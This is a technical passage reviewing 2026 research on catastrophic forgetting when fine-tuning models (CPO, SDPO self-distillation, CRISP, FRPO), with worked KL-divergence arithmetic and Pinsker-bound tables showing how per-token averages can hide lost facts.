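CPO is designed to limit KL on the old task without keeping old data. For small changes, that KL is close to a weighted penalty on weight changes like the one in EWC. Estimating each weight's importance would require old data, so CPO assumes that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task are the important ones and penalises further movement in them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2 percent, barely better than GSPO.

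KL on prompts from earlier tasks was much lower with CPO than with GSPO. This fits the theory, but comparing two methods can't show how closely this KL tracks forgetting.

CPO also raised the model's average on 11 general image benchmarks from 59.5 to 64.3. The model's score on POPE, a test of object hallucination, stayed at about 87 with CPO but fell to 80.8 with GSPO. But CPO lowered the score on RealWorldQA, which tests understanding of everyday scenes, from 68.2 to 49.4.

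### When self-distillation misses the nearest solution

Training a model on its own responses doesn't guarantee that it stays close to where it started. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, examined self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which one copy of the model acts as a teacher and sees extra information, such as feedback on an answer. The model in training doesn't see this information, but learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token of its own responses.

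The teacher's distribution can be accurate without being the accurate distribution nearest to the original model. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.42, "It is Canberra" 0.28 and wrong answers 0.30. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, at a reverse KL of 0.357 nats from the original. If the teacher strongly prefers full sentences, its probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.95, at a reverse KL of 1.054 nats. The additional 0.697 nats come entirely from a change of wording, which a reward for correctness alone would not favour.

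Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With a frozen teacher, SDPO learned the first two subjects better than GRPO. Its mathematics score was 56.4 percent after the first stage, compared with 44.7 for GRPO, but had fallen to 34.4 by the end. Its tool-use score ended at 9.9 percent, far below its starting score. GRPO's model ended above its starting score in every category. SDPO also changed the weights and the responses more than GRPO did.

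The worst results came from a teacher that moved 5 percent of the way towards the current model at every step. That version collapsed in the third stage and stayed near zero. The teacher and student were learning from each other, so each could reinforce the other's errors and odd behaviour. In training on mathematics alone, updating the teacher by a matching amount every ten steps and freezing it in between raised the average on five tests from 65.3 to 71.8.

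The team also compared forgetting with the similarity between the training task and each test. Scores mostly improved on tests that were either very similar to the training task or very different from it. The largest losses were on tests of intermediate similarity, such as GPQA, where the score fell from 62.9 to 55.9 percent after training on mathematics with the fast-moving teacher. Forgetting evidently depends on the old task as well as on how far the model has moved.

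Self-distillation can work well when the intended change is narrow. In *CRISP* (2026), the teacher is the same model with an instruction to be concise, and training used only mathematics problems. On MATH-500, Qwen3-14B's reasoning became up to 56 percent shorter and its accuracy rose from 93.0 to 96.3 percent. Its scores on GPQA and MMLU held up. This was a single training task, so the result doesn't contradict the failures over a sequence of four tasks.

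### How far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how far common training settings move a model from the reference model. They first trained Mistral 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it in 48 ways. These differed in learning rate, number of epochs, dataset (general instructions or school mathematics) and whether training updated all the weights or only LoRA adapters.

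Most settings moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token. Beyond 0.3, its helpfulness score collapsed. In separate runs on school mathematics, four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral showed a similar drop at about the same distance, although the larger models lost less before reaching it. A reward model supplied the helpfulness scores, so 0.3 marks the point where responses become generally poor. A model could lose facts much earlier, so 0.3 isn't a safe limit for preserving them.

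The same experiments show that how much a model forgets over a given distance depends partly on how it first learned the behaviour. Half the comparison used models trained with ordinary GRPO, and half used models trained with the team's own method, FRPO, which gives more weight to the lowest-scoring responses during the first stage of training. At similar distances, the FRPO models generally kept more of their safety training.

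Abilities within one model also changed by different amounts. After GRPO training on school mathematics, Mistral's MMLU score fell from 54.9 to 54.1, while its HumanEval coding score fell from 32.3 to 24.4.

### How an average can hide a lost fact

All of these distances are averages over many tokens, and a fact may depend on only one. Suppose a model once gave the correct name a probability of 0.9 and all other names 0.1, and training has reversed the two. The KL at that token is

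0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats.

Greedy decoding now returns a wrong name. If the name appears in a text of 1,000 tokens and nothing else has changed, the average distance is 0.0018 nats per token, less than a tenth of the smallest distance in Sabbaghi and colleagues' usual range.

An average of 0.02 over the same text adds up to 20 nats, enough for 11 such reversals. A harmless change in style could produce the same average. If every token had two possible values and training moved the probability of one from 0.50 to 0.60, the average would also be about 0.02. Two models can therefore be the same distance from the reference even though one has lost 11 facts and the other perhaps none.

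A KL penalty also does little to stop the model from forgetting the name. When the penalty is averaged over the text and has a coefficient of 0.1, forgetting the name adds less than 0.0002 to the loss, so a small gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

Pinsker's inequality converts an average distance into a limit on how much any outcome's probability can change, but this limit is useful only for short answers or very small distances. The limit is √(H · D / 2), where H is now the length of the answer. The table gives it in percentage points.

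| KL per token | 1 token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.002 | 3 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.02 | 10 | 32 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.3 | 39 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives a bound of 100 points or more, which any two models satisfy. This happens once the KL for the whole answer reaches 2 nats. At 0.02 nats per token, near the low end of ordinary fine-tuning, the formula stops giving a limit at 100 tokens, about the length of a paragraph. At 0.3 nats per token, it stops at seven tokens. The one-token column applies only if the KL at that token is known to be this small, which an average over a longer text doesn't show.

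The same arithmetic applies to a theorem in *CRISP* that caps how far the student's accuracy can fall below its teacher's at √(KL/2). The theorem's KL is a sum over the whole response, but the training code divides by the response's length. A reported loss of 0.001 nats over 4,000 tokens of reasoning would mean a total of 4 nats, which puts the cap above 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. The model kept its accuracy anyway, which is possible because most of the divergence may be in wording that doesn't affect the answer.

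Measuring KL only at the tokens that state a fact avoids the dilution, so a change of 1.76 nats would be obvious. But the developer has to know which facts to check, and could test them more directly by asking the model about them before and after training.
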